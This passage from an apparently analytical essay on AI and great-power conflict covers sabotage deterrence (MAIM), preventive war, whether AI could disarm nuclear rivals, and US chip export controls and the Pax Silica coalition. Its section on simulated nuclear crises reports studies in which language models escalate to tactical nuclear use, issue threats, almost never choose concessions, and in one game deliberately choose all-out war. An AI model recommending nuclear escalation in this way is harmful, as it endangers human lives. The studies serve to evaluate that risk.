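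Fear of retaliation might also deter China from sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might prefer a risk of American domination some years away to a risk of nuclear war now. Washington could encourage that preference by promising massive retaliation, hardening its data centres and hiding its progress. Wildeford and Delaney call this strategy risky but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed rules, and it would leave open the possibility of an American victory.

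Oscar Delaney later put rough numbers on the dispute in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China's attacks will delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying the three gives about 25 per cent, which he describes as the chance that MAIM slows AI by six months or more. But the second step already includes that delay, so on his figures its chance is 42 per cent, and 25 per cent is the chance that the United States also backs down. That leaves about 17 per cent for the most dangerous case, in which China's attacks work and the United States keeps going. These are one analyst's guesses, but they suggest that anyone who counts on MAIM to slow AI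 should also expect a considerable risk of war.

### How likely a preventive attack is

Researchers disagree widely about how likely a preventive war over AGI is. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, study the conditions that would push a state towards one. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, place Burdette and Demelash at the low end of expert opinion and Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end.

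Like Weisiger, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2025) concludes from Burdette and Demelash's work, in his newsletter *Import AI 430*, that the risk depends on whether people believe in powerful AI. Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. Officials need to understand what AI might do in order to prepare for it, but that understanding may make them readier to attack. MAIM makes the dilemma worse, because it can restrain only governments that take superintelligence seriously. Delaney argues that supporters of MAIM should want, among other policies, to make China more aware of the danger.

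Wildeford and Delaney thought convention might deter governments from bombing data centres, since the world regards such attacks as outrageous and training AI as normal. That convention has weakened. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States, and at least one American analyst has argued that Washington should consider striking Chinese data centres if China came close to AGI first. Russia may be more dangerous still. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a state with a weak AI industry might prefer outright war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing the leaders' work, and Delaney notes that Russia, unlike China, cannot protect itself by catching up.

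### Whether AI projects should be easy to attack

MAIM works best if laboratories remain easy to spy on and disrupt. Delaney suggests that MAIM's supporters should not want the highest level of computer security, because a rival that can see into a project and disable it by hacking has less reason to use missiles. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly concludes that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the standoff would be dangerously unstable.

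Yet weak security also lets criminals and smaller states steal the models. The companies are trying to tighten their security anyway, and if they succeed, enforcing MAIM will become more violent just as AI becomes more powerful.

Mazarr would go further and disperse, hide and harden the AI industry so that nobody could hope to cripple it. Under his proposal, the United States and China would also promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, and invest enough to avoid falling far behind. He says MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards, because peace then depended on neither side being able to gain from striking first. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also prefer resilience to an all-out race.

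Mazarr's plan assumes that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, unevenly across fields, so that no rival ever faces sudden defeat. If he is right, there is little reason to attack anyone's data centres. If a recursion is possible, hardening makes a rival's position worse, because the rival can neither see what is happening nor stop it. Hendrycks and Khoja think a hidden and heavily defended race would cause panic. The acceleration of 2026 makes Mazarr's gradual path less certain than it looked when he wrote, though nothing yet rules it out.

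### Earlier red lines, and who would draw them

Abecassis would keep deterrence but move the red line back to making advanced chips, or to gathering enough of them in one place to train a frontier model, because outsiders can monitor these activities more easily. A serious drawback is that a limit on computing power would delay medicines and other useful products of advanced AI. Governments would also have to act long before the danger was obvious.

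Under another proposal, a European-led coalition open to any country would set the thresholds. This has some appeal because Washington and Beijing would no longer each be the sole judge of the other's project, and countries that cannot win the race have a strong interest in nobody winning it. Hendrycks and Khoja expect even the leader's allies to be gravely concerned by a recursion, because a loss of control would threaten them too.

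Such a coalition would have trouble enforcing its thresholds. European governments could hardly threaten to bomb American data centres while depending on the United States for their own defence. They could more plausibly withhold chipmaking equipment, which would suit Abecassis's earlier red line. But this would not stop chips already running, and the United States could retaliate by cutting European companies off from its models. Open membership would matter most if the two powers themselves joined, and the coalition would then be more like an arms control treaty than a deterrent.

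### Whether a leader could reassure its rivals

All these plans try to stop a state from gaining overwhelming power. Liam Patell and Oliver Guest instead ask how the United States could convince others that it would not use such power to destroy them. They call this restraint, and they recommend it as a matter of American self-interest, since a preventive war would do great damage even to a country likely to win it. Hendrycks and Khoja had dismissed the idea, saying that American promises would not reassure Russia.

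Such a promise is unusually hard to believe. A penalty that seems huge to the United States today might seem trivial once AI has multiplied the country's wealth and power. American intentions might also change, because voters choose a new president or the same president finds that domination has become easy.

Patell and Guest show the difficulty with a simple model. The United States is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival cannot tell which. An aggressive United States would gain V from domination but incur a penalty, m, for breaking its promise, so it keeps the promise only if m is at least as large as V. Both types would make the promise to avoid being attacked, so the rival cannot use it to tell them apart. Requiring a sacrifice beforehand does not help either. An aggressive state has even more to gain than a restrained one from avoiding an early war, so it would make the sacrifice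 and wait.

The table lists their main options. Some of the costs are inferences from their account.

| Measure | What it costs the United States | Why a rival might not believe it |
|---|---|---|
| Public pledges | Its reputation, if it breaks them | A dominant state may no longer need a good reputation |
| Training AI to respect other countries' sovereignty | Models that refuse some military or scientific work | Anyone with the weights can cheaply retrain a model |
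| A larger role for Congress before any first strike | Speed and secrecy | Presidents have often acted without Congress |
| Keeping many of its AI chips in another country | The chips, if it breaks its word | It might seize them back or no longer need them |
| Weapons that can fire only after an enemy attack | Freedom to strike first, and safety if an enemy fools the sensors | It might keep other weapons |
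| Automatic shutdown of key systems after a first strike | Severe damage from a false alarm | It might build replacements without the trigger |

Giving Congress a larger role is the most familiar of these, but even that needs careful drafting. A bill introduced in 2014, which Congress did not pass, defined a significant armed conflict as combat involving members of the armed forces for more than a week. An attack by AI weapons might fall outside that definition, because it might involve no soldiers and be over in a day. The Trump administration also maintained that it did not need congressional approval to bomb Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. A Chinese official would have reason to doubt that a new law would bind a president with far more powerful weapons.

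Chips held abroad would be a more convincing pledge. The United States could use them remotely for ordinary work, while the host country could destroy them if it saw the United States begin to attack a third state. An aggressive government would then have to overpower its victim and the host at once. Patell and Guest admit that the United States is very unlikely to accept anything like this today.

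A rival is easier to reassure if it is unsure whether it is in danger. Suppose China thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, a 50 per cent chance that, if so, the United States would get it, and a 50 per cent chance that the United States would then use it to destroy the Chinese state. The combined risk is 12.5 per cent. If being destroyed is ten times as bad as fighting now, China attacks when the risk is above 10 per cent. Halving its suspicion of American intentions would cut the risk to about 6 per cent, and China would wait. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how imperfect promises could still prevent a war. The promises may also need to last only until China catches up.

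### Guarantees built into the chips

Hardware could make some of these promises easier to check. Researchers have proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, in which a tamper-resistant device attached to each AI chip checks that the chip follows agreed rules. States could use these devices to show that their models lack particularly threatening abilities, such as designing new weapons. The devices could also keep any one country from getting too far ahead, so that others would not need to trust the leader's intentions.

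The rival would have to be sure that the models it knew about obeyed the rules and that there were no others. To prove that there were no others, the United States might have to let foreigners track most of the advanced chips on its territory. Patell and Guest also warn that a model that obeys the rules might help build a later one that does not. To prevent this, developers would have to make each model refuse to help build a successor without the same limits, which nobody knows how to do reliably. Trying to do so could also be dangerous, because people might be unable to correct a rule they had got wrong.

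Limits on weapons design would not solve the problem either. A model that is very good at ordinary physics or engineering will make discoveries with military uses, so a guarantee strong enough to satisfy China might also block much of the research that makes AI valuable. Patell and Guest cite a 2025 estimate that the devices may still need several years of development.

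## Whether AI superiority could disarm a nuclear rival

Most of these plans assume that a large enough lead in AI would put a rival at the leader's mercy. This can be true of China or Russia only if the leader could remove their second-strike capability, which is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. Leopold Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence would make this possible. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest it could be done with a "transparent ocean" in which submarines can no longer hide, AI that pinpoints every mobile missile launcher, and a missile defence good enough to stop any retaliation.

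James Fearon, whose model explains preventive war, disagrees. In his chapter of the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that nuclear weapons broke the link between wealth and conquest. Before 1945, a state usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could do great harm to the enemy's people. A nuclear-armed state can destroy cities even while its army is losing. North Korea has 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet it can deter an American invasion. Fearon compares older conflicts to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can win if it cares more about the outcome. On this view, AI could make the United States enormously richer without letting it dictate to China on anything China considered vital.

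Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, reached a similar conclusion in *Foreign Affairs*. They told 80,000 Hours that an attacker could destroy a rival's weapons before launch, shoot them down in flight, or cut the communications that carry the order to fire. They expect deterrence to survive all three threats unless AI advances faster than rivals can adapt. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, is less confident and warns that a successful first strike could start and end a great-power war within hours.

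### Finding the submarines

Submarines are hard to find because seawater blocks radar and only low-frequency sound travels far through it. Modern submarines are also so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could help find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors that detect a steel hull, and satellite radar that might pick up a wake. But covering even part of an ocean would take an enormous number of underwater drones, most of which cannot stay out for long. Some sensors would also have to sit in waters where the rival could sabotage them.

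The rival could also cheaply confuse a search for its submarines, for example by playing recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* suggests using drones that imitate a submarine's signature. Fearon relays a colleague's idea that the great powers could move their missile submarines to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where no foreign navy could follow.

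To disarm a rival, an attacker has to find all of its missile submarines at once. China has six. If the United States could locate each with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, it would find all six only 53 per cent of the time (0.9 to the sixth power). At 0.99, it would find them all 94 per cent of the time. One surviving submarine carries 12 missiles, each with a single 425-kiloton warhead, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026*. Each warhead is nearly 30 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

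However, the six searches would not really be independent. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that all six boats share a home port on Hainan Island and belong to one noisy class. By one estimate, the first of them were about a hundred times louder than the quietest American and Russian submarines. In a war they would probably shelter in the South China Sea or the Bohai Sea, protected by other Chinese forces. A method that found one would therefore probably find others. In the extreme case, the United States would find either all of them or none, and a detection rate of 0.9 would give it a 90 per cent chance of complete success. But a failure would leave six boats and 72 warheads, whereas with independent searches it would usually leave one boat and 12 warheads.

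Sometimes an attacker would not need to search for China's six missile submarines. On 8 March 2026, satellite photographs showed four docked at Hainan and the other two at a shipyard in the north. Even a submarine that escaped might not threaten much of America, because its missiles cannot reach the continental United States from the South China Sea and can reach only the northwest from the Bohai Sea.

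The US Navy had a similar advantage over the Soviet Union from the 1960s to the 1980s, when it could often track Soviet submarines because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow straits to reach the open ocean. Winter-Levy says this never came close to making a first strike possible, since the Soviet Union had other nuclear weapons. China also has nuclear weapons besides those on its submarines.

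### Finding the mobile launchers

The Bulletin's figures include 132 launchers for intercontinental missiles that China can move by road. Finding all of these is much harder than finding six submarines, as the same calculation shows:

| Chance of finding each one | All six submarines | All 132 mobile launchers |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 53% | about one in a million |
| 99% | 94% | 27% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 88% |

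Winter-Levy nevertheless considers AI well suited to finding mobile launchers. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and pictures of the launchers China parades through Beijing can be used to train AI to recognize them. An attacker without an exact location could bombard the whole area where a launcher might be, and AI could reduce the number of warheads required by narrowing that area.

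But the defender can drape netting over roads, build decoy trucks, hide launchers in tunnels and move them at night or under cloud. None of this requires advanced AI. Edward Geist of RAND thinks AI may even help the side that is hiding. He describes it as a "fog of war machine" that fills the enemy's sensors with convincing fakes. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts this idea with the confidence of Hendrycks and colleagues. Geist also argues that combining all the sensor data needed for a perfect first strike may be beyond any possible computer. Winter-Levy isn't sure about that, and Fearon's argument doesn't depend on it.

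Fearon's best point is that nobody could rehearse a disarming attack. It would involve thousands of uncertain steps, all of which would have to work together the first time. To order it, a president would have to risk several American cities on an AI system's estimate. The system might report 99.9 per cent confidence that it had found every Chinese weapon, but that figure would come from simulations, and China would have been trying to deceive the sensors.

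China is more exposed to a surprise attack than these numbers suggest, because it stores nearly all its warheads away from its missiles. Kristensen and colleagues estimate, with considerable uncertainty, that only about 34 of China's roughly 620 warheads were on missiles in January 2026. They think an attack would probably follow rising tension, and possibly a conventional war, which would give China time to load its missiles and raise its alert level. That assumption is reasonable for a crisis over Taiwan, but less so if the United States acted on a secret breakthrough. Even so, Kristensen and colleagues consider it impossible to destroy every missile hidden in China's mountain tunnels.

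### Missile defence and command systems

A missile defence has less than half an hour to detect a launch, track perhaps hundreds of missiles moving at 20 times the speed of sound, and hit them. AI could predict their paths faster and might learn to tell warheads from decoys. But it would have to learn from the rival's missile tests, which the rival could stage to mislead it. Decoys are also cheaper than interceptors. Winter-Levy mentions that an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's could cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years.

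A rival could also bypass the defence. In 2021 China tested a weapon that flew about 40,000 kilometres around the world and came close to its target. Russia is developing Poseidon, an uncrewed, nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel thousands of miles. Fearon adds that a desperate state could smuggle small nuclear bombs into the United States in advance, much as traffickers smuggle drugs. He seems to doubt that AI would detect every such attempt.

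Fearon considers a first strike and missile defence separately, but an attacker would use both. American defences could probably stop a single missile. If only one Chinese submarine survived, and each of its 12 warheads had a 90 per cent chance of being intercepted, the defences would stop all 12 about 28 per cent of the time, and on average about one would get through.

Whether a strike that leaves China with a few weapons counts as success is a political question. Most academic specialists think that a few surviving weapons make victory meaningless. American policy has long aimed at damage limitation, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. AI that fell well short of disarming China might still tempt a government with this view to attack, or lead China to believe that the government was tempted.

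Attacks on command systems are the hardest to assess, because AI is improving quickly at hacking and the flaws in these networks are secret. A hacker would probably gain time but not disarm the rival permanently. Some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case an attack has destroyed the government. Fearon recommends disconnecting nuclear systems from outside networks more thoroughly and backing up electronic codes with printed ones. The attacker would also have trouble testing its malware, because a test on the real network could look like the start of a nuclear attack.

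These defences are convincing if AI develops gradually. Netting and decoys are quick to install, but quieter submarines take many years, so a very fast acceleration in AI might give the leader a period in which it could do much more damage. Winter-Levy points out that the rival might not notice. It could see a sea full of new sensors, but not software that made better use of existing intelligence. Fearon's argument is therefore strongest against the claim that AI superiority would make victory safe, and weaker as a reason to believe that no leader would ever gamble.

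### What a rival might do out of fear

A rival may act on the fear of being disarmed even if nobody can disarm it. LawAI, a research institute, argues that winning the race to AGI will not let anyone rule the world if nuclear deterrence survives, and that if AGI threatens deterrence, states will take dangerous steps to preserve their ability to retaliate, whoever wins. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that all nuclear powers would move towards hair-trigger alert and would then have to take ambiguous warnings more seriously.

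One response is to build more weapons. China's stockpile has roughly tripled since 2020, when the Pentagon put it in the low 200s, and China has built about 350 new missile silos. The Pentagon expects more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, though it has overestimated China's growth before. AI was probably not the original reason for the buildup, because work on the largest silo fields began in March 2020, well before the current AI race. Fear of a first strike probably contributed, since Chinese military writings stress the need for weapons that can survive one. Russia's reasons for building Poseidon seem similar. Fearon attributes it partly to Russian worries about American missile defence, which cannot stop an attack as large as Russia could launch. A larger arsenal might also calm Chinese leaders by making them less afraid of losing it.

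China is also dispersing its nuclear forces. Its new silo fields are deep inland, beyond the range of American conventional cruise missiles, and it has built new bases for mobile launchers. Such measures have their own dangers, because trucks that drive faster to avoid detection have more accidents, and crews that use their radios less to stay hidden are harder to control.

There is some evidence that China is preparing to launch its missiles before an incoming attack lands. The Pentagon counted five Chinese early-warning satellites in early 2025. In a 2021 exercise, a missile battalion learned that an enemy strike would "kill" it in five minutes, and its commander ordered an immediate launch instead of an evacuation. Kristensen and colleagues caution that this does not prove a change of policy, because the same training would help the force survive a surprise attack. They also don't know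 whether the battalion's missiles were nuclear.

China has gone less far in delegating control of its nuclear weapons. The Central Military Commission still tightly controls launch decisions, and corruption in the missile force has probably made leaders more reluctant to hand over warheads. Some American officials say that submarines on patrol now carry warheads, which would be a large change from past practice, but nobody has confirmed this publicly.

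Only a few states have moved towards automating nuclear launch. Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, the Soviet "dead hand", which can pass launch authority down the chain if an attack cuts off the leadership. In 2022 North Korea said that if an attack endangered its nuclear command system, a strike would follow "automatically and immediately". Some American analysts want an AI version of the dead hand. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) quotes two of them, Lowther and McGiffin, who argue that hypersonic and stealthy missiles leave too little time for a human decision. It also gives the opposing case, that automation would make nuclear war more likely.

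Seven of the nine nuclear states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will control the use of nuclear weapons. But the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* notes that they have not agreed on definitions or means of enforcement. A state could keep its promise while letting AI interpret the warning data and recommend a response.

### AI models in simulated nuclear crises

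In an early test of what such recommendations might look like, Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both players announced an intention and secretly chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program occasionally replaced a choice with a more aggressive one to imitate accidents. The table shows how often each model reached each level at least once in a game.

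| Model | Nuclear signalling | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The accident rule caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars. Gemini chose the only deliberate one, by the fourth turn of a scenario about fear of a first strike. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. That difference matters for launch on warning, which would impose a deadline of minutes.

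A much larger experiment found more restraint. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 151 scenarios to eight models, varying the wording and the country they advised, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of answers, but chose to threaten their use in 8 to 22 per cent. Threats and use together averaged 31 per cent when the models advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Some of that gap may reflect the countries' actual policies.

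The two results are closer than they look, because Payne counted games and Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. A player with a 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them at least once in about 28 per cent of 16-turn games, roughly the average length of Payne's. That is still far below his 64 to 86 per cent. The build-up of threats over many turns may explain some of the difference. Payne's instructions may also contribute, since he gave one side a risk-tolerant leader and, in at least one scenario, told a player that its opportunity might not come again.

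Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tests a situation closer to that of a disarmed rival. Only one of two fictional countries has nuclear weapons, and launching them wins the game at once, so the other cannot retaliate. Nine models received the same history of nine rounds and chose the next move, with only the language of the prompt changing. Some recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

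Models often gave different advice even when asked the same question in the same language. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and in 24 per cent of the crisis cases a model recommended a nuclear threat or attack in some runs and a non-nuclear response in others.

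## Chip export controls, the Pax Silica coalition and China's response

To keep its lead in AI, the United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them since October 2022. Since December 2025 it has also been organising its partners around the chip supply chain, in a coalition called Pax Silica. These policies are the closest available evidence of what happens when a country pursues dominance in AI.

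### Why chips are the lever

An AI chip combines logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that supply them with data. No country makes all of this alone. Nvidia, an American company, designs the most widely used AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes the logic dies. TSMC's most advanced factories need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines to print the finest circuits, and only the Dutch company ASML builds these machines. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the HBM.

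China is well behind at each of these steps, according to estimates by Epoch AI:

| Step | Leader | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| Designing AI chips | Nvidia (United States) | Huawei's best chip has about half the computing power of Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022 |
| Building EUV machines | ASML (Netherlands) | Probably none until after 2030 |
| Making logic dies | TSMC (Taiwan) | SMIC fits about half as many transistors into the same area |
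| Making HBM | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea) | CXMT is about two generations behind |

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are much weaker, however. Their combined computing power would equal that of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's total, which would equal 23 million H100s. Huawei's output depends on foreign high-bandwidth memory that it stockpiled or smuggled in earlier years and will probably use up in 2026. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, the combined computing power of Huawei's chips could stay near 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

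Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including China's own chips. Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries. With those included, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put China's share of the world's AI computing power at about an eighth in April 2026.

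### From the first controls to the Diffusion Rule

China was once much closer to the United States in AI chips. *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* points out that in 2019 Huawei launched an AI chip made with TSMC's 7-nanometre process, a year before Nvidia sold one of that generation. In 2020 the first Trump administration cut Huawei off from TSMC. It had also kept EUV machines out of China, including one that SMIC ordered in 2018. SMIC has been stuck at roughly 7 nanometres ever since.

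On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration barred sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, said it was concerned with chips "critical for military advantage". The limit depended partly on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia sold China the H800, an H100 with slower connections. A year later BIS switched to a limit on performance density, or computing power per unit of chip area. It also extended the licensing requirement to 43 countries to stop companies from routing chips through third countries (Mondaq, *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*).

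In December 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to its export controls. By then its stated aims went well beyond the Chinese military, so Chinese leaders could see that the United States wanted to hold them back. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, the new rules were meant to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its domestic chip industry.

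The Biden administration's last major step was the AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, a week before it left office. Chinese companies had been renting chips and building data centres abroad. ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* reported that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data centre capacity in a few years, as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. The new rule required a licence to send advanced chips almost anywhere and divided the world into three tiers. Eighteen close partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy with few restrictions. China and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost nothing. All other countries had quotas, including Israel, India, Singapore, the Gulf states and Poland, a NATO ally. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models.

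The Trump administration announced in May 2025, just before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* notes that BIS did not say what would replace it. This seems to have accidentally opened a gap. *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026), Senate testimony by a former National Security Council official, explains that the rule had absorbed older restrictions on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Once enforcement stopped, a Chinese company still could not buy Nvidia's newest chips, the Blackwells, for use at home, but its Malaysian subsidiary apparently could. BIS did not tell companies until 31 May 2026 that such sales needed a licence.

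### The chips China turned down

American policy on weaker chips changed even more often. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, then allowed them in July. In December it approved sales of the H200, which is almost six times as powerful as the H20, according to the think tank IFP. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029.

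Hardly any H200s seem to have arrived in China. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* reports that Beijing told companies to use Nvidia chips only in their operations abroad, while American licences allowed them to use the H200 only inside China. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* reports that by November 2026 Beijing was withholding approval for about 600,000 H200s waiting to enter from Hong Kong, and Nvidia had stopped shipping them. Feith suggests that some Chinese officials wanted to force laboratories to rely on Huawei, or that companies were already getting better chips by other means.

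### Smuggled and rented chips

The other means were smuggling and renting. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send servers to China through Malaysia.

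Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* reports that in 2025 only eight American export-control officers were stationed abroad, one of them covering the whole of Southeast Asia. According to an indictment, when an officer visited a warehouse in the region that December, the company showed the officer dummy servers with stickers peeled from the real ones. The number of officers should reach 20 by the end of 2026.

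Renting computing power was a legal way round the controls. Mint cites IFP's estimate that renting supplied 24 per cent of China's AI computing power in 2026 and smuggling another 22 per cent, nearly half in total. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that renting supplied about a fifth of China's AI computing power, but a third of what Chinese developers can use to train their most advanced models.

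On 16 November 2026 BIS finally restricted Chinese companies' renting of computing power abroad. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States that gives Chinese-owned companies more computing power than about 760 H100s provide. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule also covers chips already in place. Data centres with Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence, and suppliers must treat a data centre's refusal to identify its customers as a warning sign. Most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, unless the buyer is American. The same BIS document formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights.

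The new rule has large gaps. A Chinese company can apparently still rent chips in Virginia. The rule also exempts chips that a company uses only for recommender systems, which choose what videos or products to show people. ChinaTalk notes that DayOne, which runs the two largest sites in the Malaysian state of Johor, gets 69 per cent of its revenue from a company that is probably ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. BIS would have to find out whether that company was using the chips to recommend videos or to train language models.

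It is also unclear how strictly the government will enforce the rule. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned days earlier after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that the authorities suspect of diverting chips to China. Huang, the best-known opponent of the controls, returned to his job with Trump's help a week after the rule came out.

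ChinaTalk estimates that each 10% of China's rented computing power that the rule actually blocks will delay China's supply of computing power for frontier training by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028. The rule would have to block about half of the rented computing power to cause the six-month delay in the essay's title. ChinaTalk warns that the delay in what Chinese models can do will probably be shorter.

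### What Chinese companies say the controls cost

Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the problem was the bans on advanced chips and that "money has never been the problem". Allen also cites Liang's estimate that American restrictions forced Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power for the same result. In May 2025 a vice-president of Tencent's cloud business called the chip shortage its most severe problem.

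The reaction to the November rule was similar. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that less access to computing power could delay a future model and that "it sets everyone back in China". Alibaba's chief executive said the company might scale back its data-centre plans. Domestic chips cannot fill the gap quickly. SMIC is running at 98 per cent of capacity, and The Straits Times reports that buyers such as DeepSeek face waits of more than a year for the latest chips. An analyst at Maybank expects start-ups such as Moonshot AI, which makes the leading open-weight model, to suffer most, because they would have to rent computing power from larger rivals.

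These statements are fairly good evidence that the controls hurt, even though a chip shortage is a convenient excuse for a late model. Executives usually want to reassure investors, and admitting the harm can only encourage Washington to keep the controls.

### Pax Silica and the American AI Exports Program

The Trump administration wants other countries to adopt American AI, as well as to deny chips to China. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data centre equipment, models, security and applications to sell abroad, and the government helps the groups it selects with loans and diplomacy. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who runs Pax Silica, said in the Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* that the United States must make the best technology, secure its supply chains and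 ensure that "American-led systems are the global default".

Pax Silica deals mainly with supply chains, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Kertai (2026), in *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, lists seven founding members in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. India joined in February 2026 and the European Union in June, and the coalition had 25 members by August. A separate statement on AI opportunity, signed by 35 countries, asks less of its signatories. Taiwan was not on the June list of members in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026), perhaps because most members do not recognise it as a state.

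On 15 November 2026 ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The full text, in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), commits them to very little. They agree on what counts as sensitive technology and critical infrastructure, call protecting it "a shared endeavor", and resolve to set up working groups. The five proposed groups would cover policy, the use of AI in industry, supply chains, secure trading hubs, and the security of AI systems. The declaration contains no limits on exports to China and no penalties, and it does not oblige the United States to keep supplying the others. A footnote explains that for some signatories "super intelligence" just means artificial intelligence.

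The Netherlands belongs to Pax Silica but did not sign this declaration. That matters because the chipmaking equipment company ASML is Dutch, and Feith considers controls on such equipment possibly the most important. He complains that Dutch and Japanese companies still sell China enormous amounts of equipment, parts and servicing that American rules bar American companies from selling. A bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, would press both governments to match the American restrictions. If they refused, it would use American law to block their companies' sales of products that contain American technology.

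The day after the signing, BIS published its rule on rented chips. Singapore, a new signatory, was among the five countries that now needed licences. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the rule imposed new licence requirements on the United Arab Emirates, and that chip designers based in Israel could not qualify for one of the two kinds of approval they need to have advanced chips made. All three countries had been in the middle tier of the Diffusion Rule. Helberg says that America's opponents use dependency "as a leash". Members of Pax Silica could fairly ask whether they are becoming dependent on the United States in the same way, particularly after it cut allies off from two of its models in June.

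### China's countermeasures

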